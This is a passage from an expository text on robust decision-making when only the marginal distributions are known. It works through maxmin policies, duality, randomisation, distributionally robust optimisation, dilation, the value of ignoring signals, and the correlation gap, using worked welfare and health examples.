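The maxmin rule asks for the policy with the highest worst-case value, which looks harder because it places a minimisation inside a maximisation. The dual removes the difficulty by turning the inner minimum into a maximum. Two maximisations in a row are just one, so the whole problem becomes

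maximise Σ_i p_i α_i + Σ_j q_j β_j over a, α and β

subject to α_i + β_j ≤ w_ij(a) for every i and j.

If welfare w_ij(a) and the limits on the policy a are both linear in a, finding the best policy is a single linear programme. With 50 income bands, 50 levels of health and a policy described by 20 numbers, it has 120 unknowns and 2,500 main constraints. Budget shares, subsidies per person and lottery probabilities usually enter welfare linearly. So do the payments in Carroll's selling problem, where the buyer's incentives add further linear constraints. If welfare is instead concave in the policy, the problem is still convex and standard methods can solve it.

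Policies A and C, each with a worst-case value of 0, show what the programme can find. Let the decision-maker run A, which helps the ill who are poor, with probability λ, and otherwise C, which helps the ill who are not. The constraints for the four cells are

- poor and ill: α_poor + β_ill ≤ 10λ
- not poor and ill: α_rich + β_ill ≤ 10(1 − λ)
- poor and well: α_poor + β_well ≤ 0
- not poor and well: α_rich + β_well ≤ 0

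where "rich" is short for "not poor", and the objective is 0.4α_poor + 0.6α_rich + 0.3β_ill + 0.7β_well. Setting λ = ½ and β_ill = 5, with the other three at zero, satisfies everything and gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The reason is easy to see. A fair lottery yields 5 units in expectation for each ill person, poor or not, and 30% of people are ill. Two policies that each guarantee nothing combine into one that guarantees 1.5, well above the 0.9 that policy B guarantees.

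We can prove that no other lottery does better by multiplying the four constraints by 0.15, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45 and adding them. The left-hand sides sum to the objective and the right-hand sides to 1.5λ + 1.5(1 − λ) = 1.5, so the objective cannot exceed 1.5 for any λ.

These four multipliers are the dual variables of the combined programme, and they are also the cells of the coupling with t = 0.15. This is the *least favourable coupling*, under which the best policy for that coupling earns no more than the maxmin value. Under it, A and C both earn 1.5 and B earns 0.9, so no policy or lottery over the three can earn more than 1.5. Independence (t = 0.12) is more favourable because C earns 1.8, so repeating the calculation with the cells of the independent table gives only an upper bound of 1.8 on the objective.

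The least favourable coupling has four positive cells, one more than a worst coupling for a single policy needs. With K basic policies, a least favourable coupling may need up to m + n + K − 2 positive cells, so the coupling that limits the decision-maker to her guarantee can be less extreme when she has more policies to choose from.

### The game against nature

Game theorists describe the same problem as a game in which the decision-maker chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent called nature chooses a coupling, and whatever welfare one gains the other loses. Theorems about *zero-sum games* then apply, even though the world is not assumed to be hostile.

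A player who moves second can never do worse than one who moves first, so

sup over a of inf over π of E_π[w(a, X, Y)] ≤ inf over π of sup over a of E_π[w(a, X, Y)].

The left-hand side is the maxmin value, and the right-hand side is what the decision-maker could guarantee if she saw the coupling before choosing. If she must pick A, B or C outright, the left-hand side is 0.9. The right-hand side is 1.5, because at every t either A or C earns at least that much. Allowing lotteries raises the left-hand side to 1.5, making the two sides equal.

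The *minimax theorem* gives general conditions for equality. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for games with finitely many moves and lotteries over them, and later versions cover infinite sets. Equality holds if the set of policies is convex (any mixture of two policies is also available), welfare is concave in the policy, and the coupling set is convex and compact. The two conditions on the coupling set hold almost automatically. A mixture of couplings is itself a coupling, and expected welfare is linear in the coupling.

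Compactness means, roughly, that a sequence of couplings cannot converge to something outside the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that a set of distributions is compact in the relevant sense if it contains its limits and if a single bounded region holds nearly all the probability under every distribution in the set. The marginals ensure the second property. If 99.5% of people have incomes in one range and 99.5% have medical costs in another, then at least 99% fall in both ranges under any coupling. For the infimum to be reached, welfare must also be lower semicontinuous, which rules out functions that are higher at a boundary point than just beside it. The previous section's payment, which was due whenever X + Y was at most 1, violates this condition, which is why no coupling reached its infimum of 0.

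If equality holds and both sides reach their optimum, the game has a *saddle point*, a policy a* and a coupling π* that are best replies to each other. Then a* is a maxmin policy, because for any other policy a,

V(a) ≤ E_π*[w(a, X, Y)] ≤ E_π*[w(a*, X, Y)] = V(a*).

The first step holds because V(a) is the lowest value over all couplings, the second because a* is the best policy against π*, and the third because π* is the worst coupling for a*.

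Economists use this chain in a method of proof called *guess and verify*. They guess a policy and a coupling, by any means, and then check that the policy is optimal for a decision-maker who believes that coupling is the true one, and that the coupling is the worst one for that policy. The first check is an ordinary problem with a known distribution. The second is a transport problem, with the α's and β's as its certificate.

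Indifference conditions often help in guessing the solution. Nature's coupling should make the decision-maker indifferent between the policies she mixes, so 10t = 3 − 10t and t = 0.15. Her lottery should make welfare the same at every t, so λ = ½. Constant welfare does not prove that a policy is optimal, since B's welfare is also constant and the fair lottery beats it at every t. To prove that separate pricing is optimal in the worst case, Carroll therefore constructed a joint distribution under which no selling scheme earns more.

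The least favourable coupling also shows which new facts are worth learning. The age data narrowed t to between 0.1 and 0.3 and switched the choice among single policies from B to A. But the least favourable coupling, t = 0.15, is still possible, so 1.5 is still the most that any lottery over the three policies can guarantee. Information raises the maxmin value only if it rules out every least favourable coupling. If the decision-maker learned that t was at least 0.2, for example, she could guarantee 2 by running A alone.

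### When the lottery helps

In ordinary expected-welfare problems, a lottery never beats the best single option, because its value is an average of the options' values. When the distribution is unknown, a lottery sometimes does better, and *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* investigates when. Randomising is clearly useful if the available policies are few and separate, as with A, B and C. If the decision-maker can run both A and C at half strength, she gets 5 units for each ill person without tossing a coin, so she doesn't need to randomise.

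Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) credit Howard Raiffa with the idea of tossing a coin to guard against unknown probabilities. In 1961 he wrote about bets like the following. An urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who bets on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails wins with probability one half, whatever the proportions.

Everything depends on the order of events. The calculation for the A–C lottery assumed that the coupling was already in place when the coin landed, or at least that it could not respond to the result:

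min over t of [½ × 10t + ½ × (3 − 10t)] = 1.5.

If nature moves after seeing the result, it can choose t = 0 whenever the coin selects A and t = 0.3 whenever it selects C. The value is then

½ × min over t of 10t + ½ × min over t of (3 − 10t) = 0,

and B is the better choice again. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) states the condition for problems with many periods. Randomising makes the order of the two optimisations irrelevant if nature sees only the probabilities of the decision-maker's actions, but not if it sees the action she actually takes.

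*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models people whose beliefs fall in between. They believe that nature first chooses a scenario, which is a set of possible distributions, and picks a distribution from that set only after they have moved. Suppose the two scenarios are that t is at most 0.15 and that t is at least 0.15. In the first, A could earn as little as 0 and C as little as 1.5, so the fair lottery is worth 0.75. In the second, the roles of A and C are reversed, and the lottery is again worth 0.75. The lottery has lost half its value and is now worse than B, which is worth 0.9.

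For poverty and illness, it seems reasonable to assume that nature moves first, since the overlap in the population is fixed before any coin is tossed. This assumption is less safe if people can react to the scheme, for instance by changing the income they report once they know which scheme is running.

A second difficulty remains even if nature has already moved. Once the coin has selected A, the decision-maker has a policy whose worst-case value is 0, and she might wish to drop it for B. Grünwald and Halpern analyse a similar change of mind. An agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, knowing only that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. If she always predicts 1, she errs a third of the time under every joint distribution. Before predicting, she sees another variable X, whose relation to Y is unknown, so the probability that Y is 1 given the value she sees could be anything. If she now applies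 the worst-case rule to these updated probabilities, she predicts by tossing a fair coin and errs half the time. She knows before seeing X that she will want to switch from always predicting 1 to tossing the coin.

Grünwald and Halpern trace the inconsistency to two different games. If the opponent must choose the joint distribution before X is drawn, the decision-maker should predict 1 both before and after she sees X. If the opponent can wait until X has been drawn, she should toss the coin in both cases. By the same reasoning, a decision-maker who believes that the overlap was fixed before she tossed the coin should stick to the result.

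Timing also matters in experiments by psychologists and economists, who often ask subjects to make many choices and pay them for one drawn at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* discusses the worry that this draw lets subjects hedge. A subject who bets on an unknown event in one task and on its opposite in another has an even chance of winning, whichever event occurs, and so may appear not to mind unknown probabilities. This argument holds only if subjects treat all their choices as a single decision and believe that the unknown event is settled before the draw.

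### Fixed marginals among other sets of distributions

Operations researchers call this family of methods *distributionally robust optimisation*. The decision-maker specifies a set of distributions, the *ambiguity set*, and chooses the policy whose worst-case performance over that set is best. Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. The coupling set is one such ambiguity set, and they trace it back to George Boole's 1854 work on the probability of a compound event when only the probabilities of its parts are known.

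Sets that fix only a few averages, such as means and variances, are called *moment sets*. For variables coded 0 and 1, the mean determines the whole marginal, so a moment set built from means equals the coupling set. For other variables, the moment set is larger. In the reservoir example, with the overflow at 1.5 metres, the largest possible overflow probability depends on what the planner knows about the two rivers.

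| What the planner knows about the rivers | Largest overflow probability |
|---|---|
| Each has mean 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Each has mean 0.5 and variance 1/12 | 0.571 |
| Each is uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Each is uniform, and they are independent | 0.125 |

In the first row, the worst case has both rivers at 0.75 metres two thirds of the time and dry otherwise. In the second, both are always at either 0.75 or about 0.17 metres. No river has only two levels. Kuhn and colleagues note that moment sets typically contain distributions with only a few possible values, even when ample data could rule them out. Fixing the marginals excludes these distributions but still allows implausible pairings of river levels.

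The third common choice is to start from a reference distribution and include everything close to it. A popular measure of closeness is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It is itself the answer to a transport problem. If r is the largest distance allowed and z stands for a person's characteristics, the worst-case average welfare is

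max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[min over z′ of (w(z′) + λ d(z, z′))] − λr },

where the average is over the reference distribution and d is distance. Here λ acts as a price for moving people, and the best λ makes the total movement fit the allowance.

With the independent table of poverty and illness as the reference, a distance of 1 for each changed characteristic, and r = 0.05, the formula gives λ = 10 and 0.12 × 10 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.7 for policy A. It gives 0.75 for B and 1.3 for C, so C is the best single policy, as it was for the analyst who assumed independence. The ball excludes the least favourable table, t = 0.15, at a distance of 0.06, but includes tables in which only 25% of people are ill, which the survey contradicts.

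Kuhn and colleagues point out that, as data accumulate, the decision-maker can shrink the distance towards zero and recover the true distribution. That is an advantage over moment sets if the data record both variables together. When the data come from two separate surveys, nothing in them supports the joint reference distribution, and a small ball around it only restates an assumption with some allowance for error. The coupling set seems to me to describe that situation more faithfully, though its guarantees are much lower.

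### Marginals that are themselves uncertain

In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport*, Fan, Park and Xu (2023) let each marginal lie anywhere within its own Wasserstein distance of an estimate and leave the coupling unrestricted. Setting both distances to zero gives the usual problem with fixed marginals. They prove that the problem still has an exact dual and that the worst-case value changes continuously with the two distances, so a small enough error in a marginal changes the guarantee only slightly. They also extend the Makarov bounds to this setting.

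In the running example, suppose that each survey share could be wrong by two percentage points. The fair lottery between A and C is worth 5 times the share of ill people, so its guarantee falls from 1.5 to 5 × 0.28 = 1.4. The error in the share of poor people doesn't change the guarantee. Both results follow from the dual variables, since β_ill is 5 and the α's are zero. An analyst who has solved the programme can therefore see at once which survey most needs a larger sample.

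Fan and colleagues describe four uses for their method. Researchers can bound the effects of a treatment when they suspect that an unmeasured factor influenced who received it, choose treatments for a population unlike the one they studied, fit a model whose variables come from different files, or bound a firm's total risk. For choosing treatments, *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) compares their method, which does not require assuming a joint distribution, with an earlier one by Adjaho and Christensen, which places a single Wasserstein ball around an assumed joint distribution.

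*Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity* (2025) studies a related problem in finance. An investor holds traded assets and a claim whose dependence on them is unknown, and one of the two marginals may also vary. Standard duality results do not apply directly because they restrict the joint distribution, whereas here the restriction is on a marginal. The paper avoids this difficulty by treating the investor's choice as a random variable and optimising over joint distributions.

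### Many variables

The programmes are small with two variables, but the table has n^k cells for k variables of n values each. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion cells. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020), in *Hardness results for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems*, put the limit of general-purpose methods at about this size.

The dual has only nk unknowns, but it has a constraint for every cell. Checking a proposed bound requires finding the cell where welfare minus the bound is smallest. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà show that, for any type of welfare function, a fast method for finding the worst-case value yields a fast method for this search. Earlier work had established the converse.

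Their results show that finding the worst case is easy for submodular welfare, because the comonotone coupling is always the worst one. For supermodular welfare with many variables, the problem is *NP-hard*, even approximately, so a fast general method would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known. This hardness is the computational counterpart of the previous section's observation that many variables cannot all be in opposite order to one another.

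Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Linear and Discrete Optimization with Marginals*, study policies whose consequences are found by solving an inner optimisation problem. In one example, a clinic fixes appointment times in advance. It knows how long each type of consultation tends to last but not how the durations vary together, and it wants to limit the worst-case average of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime. For given durations, the total delay is the optimal value of a small linear programme. Computing the worst-case average of a linear programme's optimal value can be NP-hard, even if each uncertain quantity takes only the values 1 and −1. They prove this by showing that checking a single dual bound can require finding the point of a polytope whose coordinates have the largest sum of absolute values, which was already known to be NP-hard. They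 also give a condition on the inner problem that makes the worst case tractable, and explain what it implies for scheduling.

Extra information can make the computation harder. According to Kuhn and colleagues, if the decision-maker knows the joint distributions of several overlapping pairs of variables, deciding whether any overall distribution fits them all is NP-complete, even for variables with two values. Few manageable ambiguity sets exist for discrete variables, so Natarajan, Padmanabhan and Ramachandra (2023) use submodularity to build them in *Distributionally robust optimization through the lens of submodularity*.

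Flow through a network is a case that works out well. In *Distributionally Robust Max Flow*, Chen, Ma and colleagues consider a network of links with random capacities, such as roads or pipes. The planner knows the distribution of each link's capacity and wants the lowest possible average of the largest flow from one end to the other. They prove that this equals the value of

maximise v − Σ over links of E[max(planned capacity − actual capacity, 0)],

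where v is a flow that the planned capacities can carry. The planner in effect announces a capacity for each link and loses one unit for every unit that fails to materialise. Each term in the sum involves only one marginal, so the programme grows in proportion to the network and avoids the n^k cells altogether.

Suppose a road crosses two bridges in a row, each of which can carry 10,000 vehicles a day but is closed on 10% of days. Planning for 10,000 vehicles on both bridges gives a worst-case average of 10,000 − 1,000 − 1,000 = 8,000 a day. In the worst coupling, the closures never coincide, so the road is blocked on 20% of days. The average would be 8,100 if the closures were independent and 9,000 if they always coincided.

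Chen and colleagues also show how to recover the worst coupling in larger networks. They pick a bottleneck (a set of links that every route must cross) at random, then give its links their lowest capacities and the remaining links their highest. In the bridge example, each bridge is the bottleneck half of the time, and all of its closures fall in that half. A planner can use the same programme to decide where to add spare capacity. Computing the average under independence is #P-hard in general, so the worst case is easier to find for this problem.

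## When independence is the worst case

For a single policy, independence can be a worst coupling only if the policy's welfare is additive in the two variables, in which case every coupling gives the same welfare. When the decision-maker can instead choose rules that react to one of the variables, independence makes that variable useless to her, and in a large class of problems no other coupling leaves her worse off.

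### A signal worth ignoring

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for flu or tuberculosis, and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which parts or by how much. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern say that many doctors would ignore the address, and they show that worst-case reasoning supports doing so.

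Suppose the decision-maker sees X and then chooses an act a, which yields welfare u(a, Y) that does not depend directly on X. A *decision rule* δ assigns an act, or a lottery over acts, to each value of X. Let a* be the act with the highest average welfare under the marginal distribution of Y, and let v = E[u(a*, Y)] be that average. Then the rule that chooses a* whatever the value of X is maxmin optimal, and its worst-case value is v.

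Under the independent coupling, Y has the same distribution whatever the value of X, so no act δ(x) yields more than v on average, and neither does the rule as a whole. The worst-case value of any rule is therefore at most v. Always taking a* yields v under every coupling, because its welfare depends only on Y. This rule and the independent coupling therefore form a saddle point.

The argument works for any set of joint distributions that share a marginal of Y, as long as the set includes independence. Grünwald and Halpern also let the marginal of Y vary, and require the set to contain an independent joint distribution for each possible marginal of Y. Their statement omits the condition that the set must be convex. Suppose it contains only two distributions, and (X, Y) is always (0, 1) under one and always (1, 0) under the other. X and Y are constant under each distribution, and so independent,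 but X determines Y and ignoring it would be foolish. This cannot happen in a coupling set, where the marginal of Y is fixed.

The decision-maker must also be free to choose an act for each value of X separately. She didn't have that freedom in the lottery over policies A and C, because helping the poor meant not helping everyone else, and the least favourable coupling was t = 0.15 instead of the independent t = 0.12.

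Now return to the task of predicting Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, and suppose that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Four rules have these error rates:

| Rule | Best coupling | Independence | Worst coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Predict that Y equals X | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Predict that Y differs from X | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

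Either rule that uses X could halve the error rate, but the decision-maker doesn't know which one would, and the other would err five times in six. Always predicting 1 is the only one of the four rules that never errs more than a third of the time.

### Dilation

If the decision-maker sees X and then works out what she knows about Y, she will often know less than before. The statistician Peter Walley gave an example. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, including always matching it or always differing from it. Before any toss, the probability that the second lands heads is ½. Once the first has landed heads, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because it equals the probability of two heads, which lies between 0 and ½, divided by ½. The same is true if the first toss lands tails.

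Statisticians call this *dilation*. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler say that an observation dilates an event if, for every possible result, the range of probabilities for the event after the result strictly contains the range before it. In the running example, 30% of people are ill. The share who are ill is t/0.4 among the poor, which could be anywhere from 0% to 75%, and (0.3 − t)/0.6 among everyone else, which could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. An official who asks about an applicant's income will therefore be less sure about the applicant's health, whatever the answer.

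Some philosophers regard this as a reason to give up sets of probabilities altogether, because learning something relevant ought to reduce ignorance. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that the most startling examples are ambiguous about whether the two events are independent. If the decision-maker knows that they are, dilation cannot occur. It occurs when she can't rule out a dependence in either direction. Walley's first toss is highly informative whether the second always matches it or always differs from it, but the two cases have opposite implications, and the observer doesn't know which one holds.

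By a 1993 theorem of Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, dilation can occur in a closed and convex set of distributions only if the set contains a distribution under which the event and the observation are independent. The same condition makes ignoring the signal optimal. If the official learned that the overlap t was at least 0.2, independence (t = 0.12) would be ruled out. The share of ill people would then be 50% to 75% among the poor and at most 17% among everyone else, so an applicant's income would be useful again.

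Knowing the marginal distribution of X also limits how bad the worst case can be. Suppose that Y is 1 for 99% of people. If X splits the population into equal halves, Y must be 1 for at least 98% of each half. Grünwald and Halpern leave the distribution of X open, so the probability that Y is 1 given X could be anything from 0 to 1, even though Y is 1 for 99% of people overall. A decision-maker who applied the worst-case rule to that range would toss a coin and be wrong half the time, when she could have been wrong only 1% of the time by always predicting 1.

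### The best plan and the best act

Suppose a government can offer each person a place at a clinic. A place costs 2 units and is worth 10 to someone who is ill and nothing to someone who is well. Offering everyone a place yields a net 10 × 0.3 − 2 = 1 unit per person under every coupling. By the theorem, no rule that uses income can guarantee more.

Now a poor applicant arrives. It may be that no poor person is ill, in which case offering a place would lose 2 units, so an official who applies the maxmin rule at this point will turn the applicant away. She will also turn away the next applicant, who is not poor, because it may be that only poor people are ill. She offers no places and earns 0. She could have predicted this before she asked anyone about income, and she would have done better not to ask.

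Her mistake, if it is one, was to act on two fears that can't both be right. She turned the poor applicant away for fear that no poor person is ill, and the other applicant for fear that only poor people are. But 30% of people are ill, so if no poor person is ill, half of everyone else must be.

Grünwald and Halpern give a general condition under which planning before observing X and reacting afterwards lead to the same decisions. The set of distributions must contain every combination of a possible distribution of X with possible distributions of Y given X, one for each value of X. Coupling sets usually don't meet this condition because the fixed marginal of Y prevents the conditional distributions from being chosen independently of each other.

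They trace such conflicts to two games, in which the opponent chooses the joint distribution either before or after X is drawn. An opponent who chooses afterward learns X at the same time as the decision-maker and may make better use of it, so the decision-maker can be worse off if she looks at X. In the clinic example, such an opponent could replace the population between one applicant and the next, and an official has little reason to guard against that. It is less obvious which game is the right model for a decision-maker who faces only one case and never made a plan.

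In the Monty Hall problem, neither ignoring the signal nor applying the worst-case rule after updating is the best plan. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or 3 to reveal a goat. She can then stay with door 1 or switch to the other closed door. She doesn't know how the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1, so she doesn't know the joint distribution of the car's position and the opened door.

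Always switching wins whenever the contestant's first pick, door 1, was wrong, which happens two thirds of the time however the host chooses which door to open. No strategy does better, because the car is never more likely to be behind door 1 than behind the other closed door. The theorem about ignoring X does not apply, because the host never reveals the car, which makes independence impossible. A contestant who ignores the opened door and picks at random from all three wins a third of the time.

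A contestant who updates finds that the probability of the car being behind door 1 is somewhere between 0 and ½. Grünwald and Halpern have her toss a coin between the two closed doors, which wins half the time. But always switching also wins at least half the time given what she has seen, so the worst-case rule ranks the two strategies equally. After updating, the rule therefore allows the best strategy, which is to switch, but doesn't favor it over the coin toss.

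Grünwald and Halpern use the example to test a broader family of methods, in which the decision-maker sorts the values of X into groups and updates only on which group the observed value belongs to. Putting all the values in one group amounts to ignoring X, and giving each value its own group is ordinary updating. These methods have a different advantage, *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. They extend the idea to sets of probabilities and prove that any updating method that is calibrated, and as precise as calibration permits, must belong to this family. Someone who insists on calibration may therefore have to give up some worst-case welfare.

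### Refusing free information

I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an expected-utility maximiser should always accept free information. She has a single joint distribution, and for each value of X, the best act given that value has at least as high an expected utility as a* does given that value. The same is true on average over X, so observing X can't lower her expected utility.

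If the clinic official knows that she will apply the worst-case rule afresh to each applicant, she should be willing to pay up to 1 unit per person not to learn their incomes. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld think a decision rule should be rejected if it leads people to refuse free information. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) describe the conflict as a puzzle, because it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but it also seems that rational people may have imprecise beliefs.

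In Grünwald and Halpern's games, seeing X never harms the decision-maker when the opponent must choose first, because she can still use a rule that ignores X. The signal doesn't improve her worst case, but she has no reason to pay to avoid it. Seeing X leaves her worse off only if she then abandons her plan.

This reply works for someone who can keep to a plan, but she must then offer the poor applicant a place even though that act, judged on its own, has a worst case of −2 and refusing has a worst case of 0. She has to say that she cares about the worst case for the whole population, not the worst case among poor applicants. Kadane and colleagues could fairly answer that the maxmin rule doesn't explain why, and that an expected-utility maximiser never needs such an explanation. The main issue is whether the criterion ranks whole plans or single acts, because a decision-maker who applies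 it to single acts will sometimes pay to avoid free information, while one who applies it to plans can always accept it.

Walley avoided the conflict by giving up complete rankings. In his approach, one rule is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Grünwald and Halpern note that ordinary updating is then the only correct method. After the official learns that an applicant is poor, offering a place could lose 2 units or gain as much as 5.5, so neither act is better. She no longer contradicts her plan, but she has no basis in this ranking for choosing between the acts.

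Another remedy is to put probabilities on the couplings, so that Good's argument applies again. Grünwald and Halpern warn that this can go badly when the decision-maker uses a convenient prior that doesn't reflect her actual beliefs. Suppose the doctor knows that 45% of her patients with certain symptoms have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, and she puts a uniform prior on how address relates to disease. After one earlier patient from the north of the city turns out to have tuberculosis, her probability that the next northern patient has it is 4p/(p + 3), where p is the overall share with tuberculosis. This is 52%, so she switches to treating northern patients for tuberculosis. If address is in fact irrelevant, the switch raises her error rate for them from 45% to 55%. With more records, her estimates approach the truth and the problem disappears.

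In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth reaches a similar conclusion without any unknown coupling. Good's argument assumes that people are certain they will update correctly. If they are not certain, it can be rational for them to refuse free and relevant information.

### Several sources with unknown correlation

A decision-maker often knows how reliable each of several signals is but not how the signals are related. For example, she may not know whether two doctors based their opinions on the same test. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) studies which signals she should use.

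In the main example, a health agency must write a guideline for a new Covid treatment. Each patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. The treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu. One study has measured how common coughing is with each disease, and another has done the same for fever.

| | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | 90% | 50% |
| Flu | 50% | 90% |

No study has recorded both symptoms, so for each disease we know the totals of the two-by-two table but not its cells. Treating everyone who coughs earns ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 on average, and treating everyone without a fever earns 6.5. An analyst who assumed the symptoms were independent within each disease would treat everyone except those with a fever and no cough, and would expect to earn 8.75. But if the assumption is wrong, this rule could earn as little as 7.5.

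De Oliveira and colleagues prove that, with two possible states and two acts, using only the best single source always gives the highest guarantee. The agency should therefore look at coughs and ignore fevers. If one source is strictly the best, and every signal can occur in every state, then any rule that uses another source has a lower guarantee.

To see why, let c be the share of Covid patients that a guideline treats and f the share of flu patients it treats. Its average payoff is 15c − 10f. Each symptom is a source of information that, on its own, makes certain pairs (c, f) achievable. For any two sources, there is a coupling of their signals under which using both achieves only mixtures of the pairs that one source or the other achieves alone. Because the payoff is linear in c and f, a mixture can't beat the best pair in it, and that pair needs only one source.

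Suppose three advisers each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. If their errors are independent, following the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. But the three might always agree, and then no method can be right more than 70% of the time. Following any one of them guarantees 70%, so 70% is the best possible guarantee.

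The majority is guaranteed to be right only 55% of the time. In the worst case, exactly two advisers are wrong 45% of the time, each pair equally often, and all three are right otherwise. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then about 0.29, which is not extreme. If the same correlation arose because the three sometimes copied one another and otherwise judged independently, the majority would be right 76% of the time. Knowing every pairwise correlation is therefore not enough to tell whether the majority is better than a single adviser, who is right 70% of the time.

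The advice to rely on one source does not extend to more complicated decisions. Suppose there is also a flu treatment, worth 30 to a patient with flu and −20 to one with Covid, and a patient can have both treatments. Using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. Using coughs for the Covid treatment and fevers for the flu treatment guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17, because each part of the payoff then depends on only one symptom. If 72% of Covid patients and 28% of flu patients had headaches, headache would be the best single symptom, with a guarantee of 16. The agency could still ignore it, because coughs are better for the Covid decision and fevers are better for the flu decision.

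With two states, de Oliveira and colleagues reduce every problem to a sequence of yes-or-no choices of this kind. They order the acts from the best one when flu is certain to the best one when Covid is certain, and use the best source for each step from one act to the next. With n acts, the agency therefore needs at most n − 1 sources, however many are available. For example, suppose it must choose between a conservative treatment worth 0 in either case, an intermediate one worth 30 with Covid and −20 with flu, and an aggressive one worth 50 with Covid and −50 with flu. Coughs are best for deciding whether to move from the conservative treatment to the intermediate one, and fevers for deciding whether to move from the intermediate one to the aggressive one. Patients with a cough and no fever get the aggressive treatment, patients with a fever and no cough get the conservative one, and the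 rest get the intermediate one. Using both symptoms this way guarantees 12, while using either one alone guarantees 10.

With three or more states, even a yes-or-no decision may need several sources. Suppose three states are equally likely, and acting gains 10 in the first and third but loses 9 in the second. One source reveals only whether the state is the third, and the other reveals only whether it is the first. With either source alone, acting is always worthwhile, for an average gain of 3.7. The two together identify the state, so the decision-maker can avoid acting in the second and raise the average gain to 6.7.

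A decision maker does not benefit from knowing that her sources are correlated only because they share a common origin. De Oliveira and colleagues show that every possible correlation could have arisen that way. She does benefit from knowing how some of the sources are related. If she knows the joint behaviour of X-rays and MRI scans but not how a new genetic test relates to them, she can treat the X-rays and MRI scans together as one source and the genetic test as another.

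De Oliveira and colleagues also assume that the correlation is fixed before anyone sees the signals. They think this suits an organisation that writes a guideline for a whole population. They suggest that letting the worst correlation depend on the signals may be more natural for a single patient whose symptoms are already known.

The paper offers its result as an explanation of why people ignore free information. If people ignored sources because attention takes effort, they would use more sources when the stakes were higher. Under the maxmin rule, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change which sources they use. The paper cites a survey in which only 16.1% of patients had sought a second opinion about their cancer treatment. This is weak evidence, since patients may skip a second opinion because they trust their doctor, are frightened or are short of time.

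### When X matters directly

The theorem about ignoring X fails if welfare depends on X as well as on Y. Suppose a clinic place is still worth 10 to anyone who is ill, but costs 6 for people who are not poor. For the poor, the clinic also provides meals, which are worth 1 more than the place costs. Let t be the share of people who are both poor and ill. Offering places only to the poor then gives welfare of 10t + 0.4, which is at least 0.4. Offering places to everyone gives −0.2, and offering none gives 0. The best rule therefore uses income, and its worst case is the coupling in which no poor person is ill, rather than independence.

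This limit matters in economics, where both variables often affect welfare directly. A seller of two goods cares about the buyer's value for each. If those values are independent, she can usually earn more than the revenue that separate prices guarantee, so independence is usually not her worst case. In regulation, a condition close to independence can be the worst case. If external benefits tend to rise with demand, the worst possibility is that the average benefit is the same at every level of demand.

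### How far independence can be from the worst case

Even when independence is not the worst coupling, its average cost may be close to the worst. Shipra Agrawal, Yichuan Ding, Amin Saberi and Yinyu Ye study costs that depend on which of several events occur, where each event has a known probability. They define the *correlation gap* as the highest average cost over all couplings divided by the average cost under independence. They prove that this ratio is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the cost is monotone and submodular, meaning that an extra event never lowers the cost and the amount it adds never grows as more events occur.

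Suppose a clinic pays a fixed cost to open on a Sunday if at least one of ten patients needs it, and each needs it with probability 10%. If the patients' needs are independent, the clinic opens on 65% of Sundays. In the worst case, exactly one patient needs it each Sunday, so it always opens and its expected cost is 1.54 times as high. With n patients who each need it with probability 1/n, the share of Sundays it opens under independence is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows, so the ratio of the two costs approaches the bound of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

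A short argument proves the bound in general. Let W be the highest average cost over all couplings, and let event i have probability p_i. Imagine that the events arrive independently over one hour, event i at rate p_i per hour. By the end, event i has arrived with probability 1 − e^(−p_i), which is at most p_i, so the average cost is no higher than under independence. Now suppose that a set S of events has arrived so far, at a cost of f(S). The cost is then rising at an average rate of

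Σ_i p_i [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

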